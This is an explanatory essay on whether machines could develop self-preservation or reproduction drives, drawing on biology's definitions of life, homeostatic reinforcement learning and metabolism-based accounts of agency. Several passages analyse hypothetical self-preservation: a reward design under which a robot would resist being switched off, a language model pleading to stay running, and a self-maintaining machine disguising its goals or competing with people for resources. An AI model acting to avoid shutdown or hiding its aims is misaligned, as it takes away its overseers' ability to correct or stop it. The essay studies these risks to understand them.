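# Self-preservation and reproduction as goals of artificial agents, and what non-biological life would need to persist

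## What the question asks about life, agents and goals

Living things maintain themselves and reproduce, and the question is whether artificial agents would come to do the same without anyone asking them to. It involves both biology, which has long tried to define life, and the theory of agents, which concerns how systems pursue goals. Biologists commonly describe life by processes such as metabolism, self-regulation and reproduction. Some of these now have counterparts in machines, such as programs that copy themselves and robots that return to a charger when the battery runs low. These counterparts raise the question of whether a machine that met the definition of life would also have the urge to survive and multiply that people associate with being alive.

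A bacterium senses the sugar around it and swims to where there is more. A program sorts a company's incoming invoices by supplier. Both take in information and act on it, and an onlooker could describe either as trying to do something. But the bacterium feeds itself by swimming and would starve if it kept going the wrong way, whereas sorting invoices does nothing for the program. The program stops when it has filed the last invoice, and if its owner then deletes it, it does nothing to prevent that. What would have to change for the program to behave more like the bacterium, and is "becoming alive" a good name for that change?

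### What biologists count as alive

Introductory textbooks define life with a list of characteristics. The University of Minnesota's *Definition of Life*, a chapter of an open biology textbook, gives eight: order (organisms consist of cells), response to stimuli, reproduction, growth and development, homeostasis (correcting deviations to keep internal variables within the limits a system needs), metabolism (taking in energy and matter to build and maintain one's own body), adaptation, and evolution. According to the chapter, a non-living thing may show one or two of these, but only organisms show all of them working together.

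Some cases are hard to classify with this list. A virus has an orderly structure and evolves, but it copies itself only inside a host cell and has no metabolism of its own. A mule is plainly alive but cannot reproduce. Defining life by reproduction would also make a single rabbit dead and a pair alive, an example the chapter takes from a joke told at a scientific conference. One of the chapter's opening puzzles is a robot that moves, responds to its environment and builds copies of itself.

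Scientists have proposed many definitions of life that are more precise than a list. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, sorts them into five families, roughly in order of appearance. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described life as something that maintains its order by consuming free energy (energy available to do work) from its environment. In 1971 Tibor Gánti proposed the chemoton, a minimal living system that couples a metabolism, a membrane and a template carrying information. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined life as autopoiesis, or self-making, in which an organisation of processes produces its own components and boundary.

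The Darwinian family includes the best-known definition of life, which NASA uses and which goes back to Gerald Joyce: "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Darwinian evolution requires reproduction, differences in reproductive success, and heritable variation, meaning differences between copies that pass to the copies' own offspring. Edward Trifonov's shorter definition, self-reproduction with variations, also belongs to this family. Definitions in the last family have no single criterion and describe life as a cluster of properties or a matter of degree.

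Each of these definitions of life has its critics. In *Artificial Life*, the philosopher Mark Bedau notes that a candle flame and a vortex also maintain a flow of matter and energy, which is a problem for defining life as metabolism. He objects to the Darwinian definition because songs and customs also evolve but aren't alive. His objection to cluster definitions, which define life by a list of properties, is the most relevant to machines. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed eight hallmarks of life, including that organisms engage in purposeful activities by means of evolved genetic programs. Bedau objects that such a list can't explain why the hallmarks occur together. If nobody knows why they do, finding seven of them in a machine gives us no particular reason to expect the eighth, which might be purposeful activity.

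People disagree about how to define life partly because they want different things from a definition. A theoretical definition states conditions that all living things meet and nothing else does, so a single counterexample refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* gives several, including that fire processes energy but is not alive, and that parasites are alive but do not sustain themselves. An operational definition only has to narrow down what researchers look at. The encyclopedia classes NASA's definition as operational and notes that it might include viruses but exclude mules. That may be acceptable for people designing an instrument to look for life on another planet, but it makes the definition a poor basis for a theory of what living things strive for.

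In *What Lives?* (2025), Bender, Kofman and colleagues asked scientists and philosophers to define life in about three sentences, and collected 68 answers. Seventeen involve autonomy, agency or goal-directedness, fourteen involve replication, reproduction, evolution or heredity, and only three involve both. About 54 per cent of the answers treat life as a matter of degree. The counts are rough, because the organisers chose the respondents and sorted the answers by hand, but they give little support to the idea that living things, by definition, want to survive and multiply.

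### Agents, goals and drives

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve some outcome. It pursues a final goal for the goal's own sake, and an instrumental goal because achieving it helps with another goal. For a delivery robot, getting parcels to the right doors might be the final goal and charging its battery an instrumental one.

A drive, such as hunger, is a lasting internal tendency that moves an agent towards a kind of outcome across many situations. If the robot charges only when it needs power for the day's deliveries, charging is an instrumental goal. If it also seeks out power on days with no parcels, and leaves other work to do so, it has something more like a drive.

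All of this vocabulary suggests that something inside the system represents the outcome, but often nothing does. A more modest term is "persistence disposition", which means behaviour that makes a system or its copies last, whether or not the system represents that outcome. The bacterium's swimming is an example because it keeps the bacterium alive, and we need not assume that the cell has any notion of being alive or dead.

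Researchers disagree about whether simple organisms have goals in a stronger sense. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, an essay on biological agency, argues that they do. On this view, matter and energy flow through hurricanes as well as living things, but only living things have goals. A hare running from a fox is really trying to escape, a goal it did not have until the fox appeared. The essay quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha, who wants to separate organisms that are agents from those that merely act as if they were. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, goes further, arguing that natural selection shaped the hare's behaviour and that the "goal" is just the aspect of fitness the behaviour serves. He argues that the additional claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report on their mental states.

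The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency need not involve conscious desire, and that its presence can be tested. She and two colleagues have defined biological agency as the capacity of a living system to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its own structures and activities. That definition may be fruitful in biology, but for machines it would settle the question by definition, since a system that did nothing towards its own persistence could not count as an agent. The plainer definition of an agent, which does not mention persistence, leaves open whether the invoice program or its cleverer successors will do anything to keep themselves running.

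In 2014, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined an agent as having a "survival urge" if its interactions with its environment have a reasonably strong influence on whether it continues to exist, and its continued existence is one of its goals. The invoice program may well meet the first condition, since its owner will replace it if it sorts badly, but it fails the second because continuing to exist is not one of its goals. A prisoner who longs to live but whose fate depends entirely on other people meets only the second. Goertzel also described a wider urge that covers copying, in which the agent's actions influence whether other agents of similar character exist in future, and its goals include their existence as well as its own.

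The answer depends heavily on what counts as a goal. Goertzel accepted implicit goals, roughly whatever function a reasonable observer would say the system is optimising. By that definition even a thermostat has a goal, and the bacterium and many self-copying programs would have an urge to survive. By a stricter definition, which requires the system to represent the outcome, neither the bacterium nor the programs would have one. People who disagree about whether a machine "wants" to survive may agree on everything it does and differ only on the definition of a goal.

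### How a machine could come to preserve or copy itself

Four quite different histories could lead a machine to preserve or copy itself, and language models may have a fifth.

An agent may have a goal because somebody built it in, and computer viruses are the plainest case. Koh and Ling (2023), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, discuss viruses such as Michelangelo and Elk Cloner, which infect the code that a computer runs as it starts up, so that starting the machine also starts the virus. These viruses copy themselves only because a programmer wrote code that makes them do so, and they would stop if somebody removed it.

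The tendency toward self-preservation may instead follow from how a system maintains itself. An animal dies if it fails to keep its temperature and water within limits, so regulating itself is nearly the same as surviving. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and it stays intact even if the room freezes. On this account, whether a machine tends to preserve itself depends on whether it regulates its own condition or only something outside it.

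Suppose a program makes copies of itself, and the copies differ slightly in ways that their own copies inherit. Versions that copy more often, or that escape deletion for longer, will make up more of the later population. John Maynard Smith, in a passage that Bedau quotes, held that any population with multiplication, heredity and variation will evolve by natural selection to become better adapted. Such selection produces, in the first place, a persistence disposition, and it needs no designer who intends survival and no body to maintain. It does need a population, so a single machine, however complicated, cannot acquire the disposition this way.

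An agent may also preserve itself as a means to another goal. A delivery robot can't deliver anything once it is switched off, so a robot that can work this out has a reason to keep running, whatever its task. This reasoning requires some foresight but no metabolism or ancestors, and an agent could do it without being alive under any of the definitions above.

Language models are programs that learn to continue text, mostly text written by people. Most people want to stay alive, and many stories are about machines that want the same. A model might therefore plead to be kept running because a plea is what usually comes next in such a story. In a chat window, the model may do no more than produce words. If it also controls files and other programs, it can carry out the next step in the story, and then it matters less that the behaviour began as imitation.

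These histories can combine in one machine, and they can look alike from outside for a while, but the right tests should distinguish them. If a second robot is certain to finish the round, the delivery robot's instrumental reason for staying on disappears, but a drive to stay on would remain. An imitated plea should appear or disappear depending on how the scene is framed. A disposition produced by selection may well evolve again after somebody removes it, as long as copying with heritable variation continues.

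### Why a definition cannot supply the drive

A definition of life classifies things as living or non-living, but it does not change what they do. Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, for example, and viruses would go on copying themselves whichever answer biologists settled on.

The same holds for software. Koh and Ling based their definition of life largely on the biochemist Daniel Koshland's seven "pillars", which include a program, a boundary, a source of energy and the capacity to regenerate. They checked computer viruses against each point of the definition and concluded that those that infect the start-up code are as alive as a bacterium. Even if they are right, meeting the definition did not give Michelangelo, one of these viruses, a wish to survive, and it copied itself just as readily before anyone applied the definition. People who reject the conclusion because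 they think life requires chemistry have just as much reason to keep the virus off their computers.

Including a survival urge in the definition of life does not help either. Goertzel suggested that any adaptive, autonomous agent with such an urge could count as a life-form. Every living machine would then want to survive, but only by definition, and one would have to check that a machine had the urge before calling it living.

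A definition of life can still be informative when one of its conditions causes behaviour. Natural selection consists of reproduction with heritable variation and unequal success, so a machine that met the Darwinian definition would be subject to selection, and one could then ask what selection favours in its surroundings. Consuming free energy to maintain order is much less informative, since a flame does something similar without seeking out fuel. In each case the mechanism explains the behaviour, so someone has to show that the machine has that mechanism and that its effect is strong enough to matter.

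Intelligence is no substitute for that evidence. De Collibus argued in 2023 that living systems evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, so a language model's fluency is no evidence either way about whether it is alive. Hintze accepts this but rejects De Collibus's further claim that the question should wait until artificial life is as complex as biological life. In animals, behaviour that kept the organism alive came first, and intelligence evolved to support it. Engineers have produced much of that intelligence without the same history, so the inference from "intelligent" to "wants to survive", which works tolerably well for animals, lacks its usual support when applied to machines.

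## Homeostasis and when self-regulation becomes self-preservation

Animals stay alive largely by keeping their internal conditions steady, and engineers have long built machines that work in a similar way. But regulation by itself does not produce a tendency to survive, since a central heating system regulates temperature and has no such tendency.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat senses one variable, the temperature of a room. Its owner chooses a set point, say 20 degrees. If the room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat registers an error of 3 degrees and corrects it by turning on the heating. The room warms, the error shrinks, and the thermostat turns the heating off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction reduces the error that triggered it.

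The human body controls its temperature with a similar loop. Nerve cells in the skin and brain sense the temperature, and when it strays from about 37 degrees, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, triggers shivering to warm the body or sweating to cool it. The set point can change, as it does during a fever, but the loop still has a sensed variable, a set point, an error and a correction.

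Animals can also correct for an error before it happens. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses an experiment in which animals received a distinctive signal and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves as soon as the signal appeared.

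A thermostat regulates only the temperature of the room, so if its set point were high enough to melt its own casing, it would keep the heating on until the casing melted. An animal, by contrast, regulates the temperature of its own body, including the organs that do the regulating. Keramati and Gutkin note that an organism whose body temperature goes above 45°C can never return to normal.

### Essential variables

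The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used the term "essential variable" for an internal quantity that must stay within limits for a system to survive. Blood sugar is an example, unlike hair colour, which can change without threatening survival.

In the late 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could restore its own stability. It had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle that moved in response to currents from the others. If a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's connections to new values, which Ashby had drawn at random, and kept changing them until the needles settled. The homeostat could recover even after someone reversed part of its wiring.

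The needles represented essential variables, but a needle stuck at the end of its range did no damage to the homeostat's circuits. The machine also could not protect its power supply. Regulating an internal variable therefore helps a machine survive only if the machine's existence depends on that variable.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a closer dependence, called vulnerability, in which an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, an agent with too little energy can't move, so it can't fetch the food it needs. A hungry animal is in a similar position because it has to hunt with the strength it has left.

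Self-regulation can keep a system intact without keeping it running. When a laptop's processor overheats, the laptop regulates its temperature, a variable its hardware depends on, by shutting down.

### A battery with a set point of 80

Keramati and Gutkin used homeostasis to explain what an agent learns to do. They built on reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards and learns the actions that bring the most reward over time. The designer usually decides what earns a reward, but in homeostatic reinforcement learning the reward depends on the state of the agent's body.

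Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the agent's internal variables, and h₁\*, h₂\* and so on their set points. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as the distance of the internal state from its set point:

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Here "drive" means a number that changes from moment to moment, which is a narrower sense than the lasting tendency described earlier.

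Suppose a robot regulates a single variable, its battery charge, with a set point of 80. With both exponents equal to 1, drive is the gap between the charge and 80. Charging from 50 to 70 reduces the gap from 30 to 10 and gives a reward of 20. Charging from 80 to 100 opens a gap of 20 and gives a reward of −20, so the robot stops at 80. A robot rewarded for every unit of charge would continue to 100 and, if it could, add a larger battery.

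The exponents determine how much large deviations matter. If n is 4 and m is 2, drive becomes the square of the gap. Charging from 50 to 70 then gives a reward of 800, while the last 10 points, from 70 to 80, give only 100. Keramati and Gutkin need exponents like these to reproduce some familiar facts about animals, such as that hungrier animals find food more rewarding. Their simulated agents also avoid risk, preferring frequent small deviations to rare large ones.

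Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the set point, provided that it discounts future rewards, giving later ones less weight. Without discounting, a robot that let its battery fall from 80 to 10 and then recharged to 80 would lose 70 in reward and gain 70 back, for a total of zero, the same as a robot that stayed at 80 throughout. If the reward at each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the recharge adds only 63 and the total is −7.

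### Why the off switch is different

Suppose a technician comes to switch the robot off while its battery is at 80, its set point. The charge will stay at about 80 afterwards, so switching the robot off creates no error in the variable it regulates. The robot also has little further reward to gain by staying on. If no charger is in reach, its battery can only run down, and being switched off would spare it the resulting losses. The robot would miss out on reward only if its battery were at, say, 50 and a charger were nearby.

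To avoid being switched off, the robot has to predict the off state, count it against the actions that lead to it, and have some way of preventing it. Prediction is hard because a robot can't learn from a permanent switch-off. Keramati and Gutkin studied a similar problem, which is how an animal can learn to avoid fatal states without ever entering one. They simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units away, and among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. Every step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment, so the agents learned to turn back long before the danger point. There is no such warning before a switch-off, because the robot is at 80 one moment and off the next. The robot would have to learn from temporary switch-offs, or have a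 model of the world that includes the switch.

The designer can make the off state count as a deviation or as lost reward. In the first case, if "off" enters the calculation as a charge of zero, going from 80 to off incurs a penalty of 80, and a robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid it. In the second, suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step that its battery spends between 70 and 90, and each later step counts for 90 per cent of the one before. Staying on indefinitely is then worth 10 points and being off is worth nothing, so the robot would accept any penalty below 10 points to stay on. Survival can be a means to reward in this way without homeostasis.

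The robot loses its incentive to resist being switched off if it instead loses points at each step according to its distance from 80. A perfectly regulated robot then scores zero for as long as it runs, the same as a robot that is off. The battery and set point are the same in both designs, so the incentive comes from rewarding time spent in range.

Yoshida and Man designed an experiment to study helping, but it also bears on this point. One simulated agent, the Possessor, chooses at each step between eating and passing food to a Partner that has no other source of food. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at every step. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both. Possessors rewarded only for regulating their own energy rarely passed food, and their runs stayed short. Showing them the Partner's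 energy level made no real difference. They learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own.

A harder version, in which the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions, gave a similar result. When the Possessor could infer the Partner's energy from outward signals but had no reward for restoring it, runs lasted about 350 steps. When the Partner's drive was also added, the best version averaged 2,812 steps. A Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food reaches the fatal limit after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors were in effect letting it starve.

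The Partner's death also ended the run for the Possessor, and the Possessors that observed the Partner's energy had some warning. A likely reason they didn't prevent it is that they were rewarded for reducing their own drive, and a well-fed Possessor had almost no reward left to lose. Yoshida and Man draw no conclusion about off switches, and these small networks may have failed to connect the Partner's hunger with the end of the run. Still, we would expect this result if regulating its own energy does not by itself give an agent a reason to keep running.

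### Building self-concern into machines

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that AI research usually treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living organisms do. They propose robots that regulate their own condition and draw on soft robotics, the engineering of flexible bodies. They expect such machines to cope better with varied environments and to have something equivalent to feelings.

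*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a small step in this direction that didn't require a robot. The experiment used a neural network whose learning rate could rise or fall depending on the handwritten digits it was classifying, so what the network computed affected how well it could go on computing. This helped the network adapt when the relationship between images and labels changed over time, and helped most when the changes were fastest. Engineers may therefore have a practical reason to build vulnerable machines, even if they have no interest in machines that want to survive.

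In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, the philosopher Matthew Sims (2022) defines self-concern as a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. Self-concern doesn't require consciousness or thoughts about oneself. His example of a machine without self-concern is a robot that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten.

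Sims argues that self-concern has three necessary conditions, which may not be sufficient. The system must control its exchange of energy with its surroundings and use the energy to maintain and produce itself. The surfaces that touch the world must carry information about the system's own condition as well as about the world, as skin does. And the parts must share the fate of the whole, so that a part that helps keep the whole going also keeps itself going. He suggests that a robot powered by bacteria in a fuel cell might come closer to meeting these conditions, because it would have to find food for the bacteria to keep its power.

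In 2022 Sims accepted that no machine yet had self-concern, and he saw dangers in building one that did. A machine with a long-term goal of maintaining itself might disguise its immediate goals, much as some animals feign death. Its continued functioning might also conflict with people's well-being, for example if it needed the same resources as they did.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) is a more recent proposal named after interoception, the sensing of one's own internal state. Under this proposal, the variables that an agent's viability depends on would shape its exploration, goals and choice of actions. Curiosity, by comparison, gives an agent a reason to explore whether or not exploring is good for it.

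*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this sort of regulation keeps an agent alive in a simulated world of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. The agents used active inference, which means they chose actions they expected to make their observations match built-in predictions, in this case that their bodies were well supplied. Hunger and thirst worsened at every step, and either could kill an agent that didn't relieve it. An agent survived a trial if it lasted 60 steps.

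The agents had only noisy readings of their own needs. In one version the agent spread its attention evenly, and every reading was correct 65 per cent of the time. In another it concentrated on the need it judged most urgent, which made that reading correct 90 per cent of the time and the others about 57 per cent. Across 11 layouts, with 32 runs of 100 trials on each, agents that concentrated on the most urgent need survived 41.4 per cent of trials, and those that spread their attention evenly survived 19.9 per cent. Concentrating on the least urgent need was worse than spreading attention evenly. Even a planner that knew the true rules of the world survived only about 66 per cent of the time.

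These agents preserve themselves in the sense that their behaviour keeps them alive, but their designers supplied the preference for a full body, and the agents looked only three steps ahead. They also had a third need, suffocation, which grew worse on water squares and which they monitored by the same method as hunger and thirst. Hunger could kill the agents and suffocation couldn't, but only because Grimbly and colleagues wrote the world's rules that way. Sims makes the related point that whether active inference or homeostatic reinforcement learning can give a machine goals of its own depends on whether the machine can go beyond the values its designers gave it.

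### Does a set point make an agent safer?

Man, Damasio and Sims treat homeostasis as a possible source of self-preservation. Others, including the AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas, see it as a way to limit what an agent pursues. An agent with a set point eventually has enough, and too much is as bad for it as too little. The robot that stops charging at 80, for example, has no direct use for every charger in the building. An agent with several needs also can't make up for neglecting one by pursuing another without limit.

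The robot might still have reason to get a spare charger. Suppose its only charger has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a failure would let the battery run down to zero. The expected deviation from the set point is then 0.8. A second charger with the same independent risk reduces it to 0.008, a gain of 0.792. A third gains less than 0.008. If the effort of acquiring a charger counts as even 0.05 on the same scale, the robot will stop at two. A set point therefore doesn't rule out acquiring resources as a precaution, but the benefit of each addition falls quickly, at least when the risks are independent, and the robot has no such stopping point if acquiring chargers takes no effort.

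The limit also applies only to variables that have set points. Keramati and Gutkin modelled overeating by adding a fixed bonus for very tasty food, which the agent received however full it was. The simulated agents ate past their set point and stayed above it. Similarly, if each 10 units of charge came with a bonus of 15 points, the robot would gain a net 5 points by charging from 80 to 90. A delivery robot rewarded for every parcel also has an open-ended goal, and a set point for battery charge does not limit that goal.

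More generally, an agent may not learn the set point its designers intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training under realistic conditions always leaves systematic deviations from the intended objective. It calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation of an imperfect objective will start to do harm. This supports designing agents to stop at "enough", but it also means that designers can't assume a trained agent will stop at 80 because they wrote 80 into the reward.

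The two views of homeostasis can be partly reconciled. A set point limits how much charge the robot seeks, but not how long it tries to maintain that charge. If the robot earns points for each step spent near 80, it may seek only one charger and still have a strong reason to keep people away from the switch. To limit the duration as well, the designer would have to make the reward independent of how long the robot runs, or give the task an end.

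### Does everything that lasts regulate itself?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues more broadly that anything that persists as a distinct thing must keep returning to a limited range of states, so it can be described as if it acted to avoid surprising ones. Surprise here means −ln p, where p is the probability of finding the system in a given state. A human body is hardly ever at 30°C, so that state has a high surprise. Keramati and Gutkin propose that their measure of drive is equivalent to surprise in this sense, which would make homeostasis a case of Friston's principle.

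The objection is that such a description fits too many things to show that any of them has a goal. Some physiologists hold that the body has no set points, and that body weight, for instance, merely settles where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always rewrite such a system with an energy function, whose lowest point serves as the set point. One can do the same for a marble in a bowl, with the bottom as its set point and its height above the bottom as its drive, but nobody expects a marble to resist being lifted out.

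A system's most probable state also doesn't have to be one in which it is running. If a warehouse robot's owners switch it off for 16 hours a day, it is off with a probability of two thirds, which gives a surprise of about 0.4, and on with a probability of one third, which gives about 1.1. If we took these frequencies as the robot's preferences, we would conclude that it prefers to be off.

When engineers use Friston's mathematics to build an agent, it affects what the agent does as well as describing it. The foraging agents of Grimbly and colleagues have preferred states in their program and use them to choose between plans. With a marble, an observer adds the set point afterwards, and the marble rolls the same way without it. We can test for this difference by interfering with the system. If someone blocks the battery robot's usual charger and it goes to look for another, the set point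 is probably guiding its behaviour. That would be evidence that the robot has a goal concerning its charge, but its response to the off switch would need a separate test.

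## Metabolism and whether a machine can have a stake in continuing

The battery robot regulates its own charge, but people made its motors, its battery and the circuit that compares the charge with 80. If it stops regulating, its parts stay intact and somebody can recharge it later. A bacterium falls apart if its metabolism stops for good, because metabolism makes its membrane and its enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference determines whether a system can have goals of its own, and therefore whether a machine could have a stake in continuing to exist.

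### Needing energy, budgeting it and building a body with it

*Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) distinguishes three senses of "metabolism", each more demanding than the last. In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist. A running program qualifies because it disappears without power.

A stricter sense of metabolism also requires a creature to budget energy. Each creature has its own store, uses it for its activities and dies when it can't replace it. Around 1950, Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved around the floor and stopped what they were doing to recharge their batteries. Boden accepts that robots like these would count as alive if budgeting energy were enough. Simulated animals with an "energy level" would not, because a number in a program is not a store of energy.

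Biologists use "metabolism" in a stronger sense, in which an organism also uses energy and matter to build and maintain its body. A cell stores energy from its food in a molecule called ATP and uses it for many jobs, including making the enzymes that process its next meal. The cell therefore makes the parts it needs to keep building itself, whereas the robots Elmer and Elsie made none of their own parts.

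This sense of metabolism also excludes software, however detailed the simulation. Boden's example is *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game about small animals called norns. Their simulated body chemistry had 255 substances, and some players mourned when a norn died. But the game contains no real glucose, and a norn's chemistry doesn't build or repair the memory chips that store the norn.

### From need to goals

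The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1968 that metabolism gives an organism a goal. He wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". An organism lasts only as long as it keeps renewing itself, whereas a stone goes on existing without doing anything.

A program stored on a disk is like the stone. It can stay there for years with the computer off, without doing anything to preserve itself. It needs constant power while running, but it can restart after an interruption if its code and data are intact.

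Need alone is too broad a criterion for having goals, because even hurricanes would meet it. Maturana and Varela's concept of autopoiesis is narrower. An autopoietic system must produce components that keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them, and these components must also form a boundary that makes the system a distinct unit.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains how the processes that maintain a cell depend on one another. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if conditions inside the cell are right. The membrane and its pumps, which are made of those proteins and fats, maintain these conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. The cell therefore can't suspend any of these processes for long.

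Autopoiesis is a special case of homeostasis in which the system keeps its own organisation steady instead of a single variable such as temperature. By contrast, the operation of an allopoietic machine produces something other than the machine itself. *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities* (Dorin, 1996) gives a clock and a sorting program as examples. A clock moves its hands but doesn't make its gears, and running the sorting program produces sorted invoices, not the program.

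If a system produces its own parts and boundary, there is a fact about what it is and when it ends. Whether anything is good or bad for it is less clear. Maturana and Varela treated this self-production, which they called autopoiesis, as all or nothing. They refused to say that processes in an organism have functions, a word they reserved for things people design. Varela later changed his mind and argued that self-production does give an organism purposes.

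Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production is not enough to give a system a stake in continuing. Suppose one cell has enough sugar for an hour and another has enough for two minutes. Both are producing themselves, so by Maturana and Varela's definition they are equally alive. The definition doesn't require the second cell to do anything about its shortage before the sugar runs out. For the shortage to be bad from the cell's own point of view, the cell must register that it is approaching a limit and act to move away from it. Di Paolo called this capacity adaptivity.

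The battery robot has a simple form of adaptivity, since it goes to the charger before its battery is empty. On Di Paolo's account, it still lacks goals of its own because it doesn't produce itself.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned these ideas into three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. The first, individuality, requires the system to set its own boundary with its surroundings rather than depend on an observer to draw it. Robots usually fail this condition. For example, whether a charging dock is part of a robot depends on what the robot's owner finds convenient.

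An agent must also be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings, a condition called interactional asymmetry. The agent changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other, and the environment doesn't usually do the same in return. This doesn't require the agent to supply all the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird steers with small movements. A diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall in almost the same way, but the diver caused the fall by jumping.

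The remaining condition, normativity, requires that the agent's actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent itself. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the patient's body but serves none of the patient's goals. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, but the cat is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

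Barandiaran and colleagues combine the conditions in a definition of agency that requires a system to help sustain itself. Like Sultan's definition of biological agency, theirs makes persistence part of being an agent, so it can't be used to predict how a machine outside the definition will behave. The argument establishes that a bacterium's behaviour can fail in a way that a stone's can't. Whether the bacterium therefore has a goal depends on how strictly one defines a goal.

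The definition isn't restricted to living organisms, and Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach can establish the agency of groups and other systems that include people. A company that runs a data centre might be a better candidate than any program on its servers, because its staff replace broken machines and its income pays for the staff and the parts. Even if the company has a stake in continuing, the program may not, since the company could stay in business by replacing it with a better one.

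### Does the organisation have to be physical?

Functionalists hold that life depends on how something is organised, not on what it is made of. The artificial-life researchers Christopher Langton and Tom Ray thought genuine life could therefore exist inside a computer. They pointed out that computers are material things that need energy, and argued that the other criteria for life are abstract.

People who think metabolism is essential to life can still accept that living things could be made of different materials. Jaeger writes that living matter differs from other matter in its organisation, not its composition. Boden allows that life might not need carbon, although she thinks it does need a complex chemistry of some kind. Maturana and Varela's definition of life names no chemicals.

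In 1977, Milan Zeleny described a computer model that used about twenty simple rules to simulate a self-making cell. In the model, catalysts turned raw material into links, the links joined into a closed membrane, and the membrane trapped the catalysts inside. If part of the membrane disintegrated, new links could repair it. Boden reports that Zeleny, Maturana and Varela all denied that the simulation was alive, because its self-production didn't take place in physical space.

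The disagreement is therefore about whether a simulated organisation counts. Jaeger thinks it doesn't, because engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, while a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read the genes. Dorin similarly points out that a program remains the same program when we move it to another part of a computer's memory, but the physical arrangement of a cell's parts is essential to what the cell is.

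A functionalist can reply that Zeleny's pattern really depends on its membrane within the simulated world. If the membrane broke and failed to heal, the catalysts would drift away and the pattern would disappear, under rules that the pattern can't change, just as a bacterium can't change the laws of chemistry. This is a reasonable reply about the membrane, but the computer's off switch isn't part of the simulated world. Even if the pattern has a stake in its membrane, it can't detect the switch or do anything about it.

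Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) take a stricter view in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*. They argue that we can't separate what an organism does from its particular materials, whereas we can make a hammer from various materials. They also stress that every organism comes from an earlier organism, so it has a history that a flame or a computer lacks. Every agent we know of in nature consists of cells, but this would also be the case if organisation were what mattered and only cells had so far had the right kind. Engineers have already made robots that repair themselves with parts from other machines, which is at least a step towards that kind of organisation in other materials.

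### Would a machine without its own goals be safe?

Jaeger concludes that machines have no intrinsic drive towards self-preservation. He argues that nobody has to tell an organism to stay alive, whereas people give an algorithm its objective, data and computing environment. He says the same of language models, whose task may be very general but still comes from outside. He doesn't expect larger models to differ, because they would still lack circular organisation. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

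Even if Jaeger is right about where goals come from, a programmed goal can influence behaviour as strongly as an intrinsic one. A chess program has no stake in winning, yet it plays better than people who care a great deal about it. Likewise, a robot programmed to avoid being switched off won't try any less hard because somebody else built its body.

The origin of a goal does affect what designers can do about it. Designers can leave a built-in survival goal out of a delivery robot and still have a working robot, whereas a bacterium that stops maintaining itself is no longer a bacterium. Jaeger's argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a machine to preserve itself merely because it is complex, but it doesn't rule out the other routes to self-preservation.

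Staying alive isn't always the overriding goal for organisms either. Jaeger notes that some sacrifice themselves, mostly for offspring, relatives or other members of their species. Biologists explain this by reproduction and kinship, which are not part of the argument from metabolism.

### Maintaining oneself and making copies

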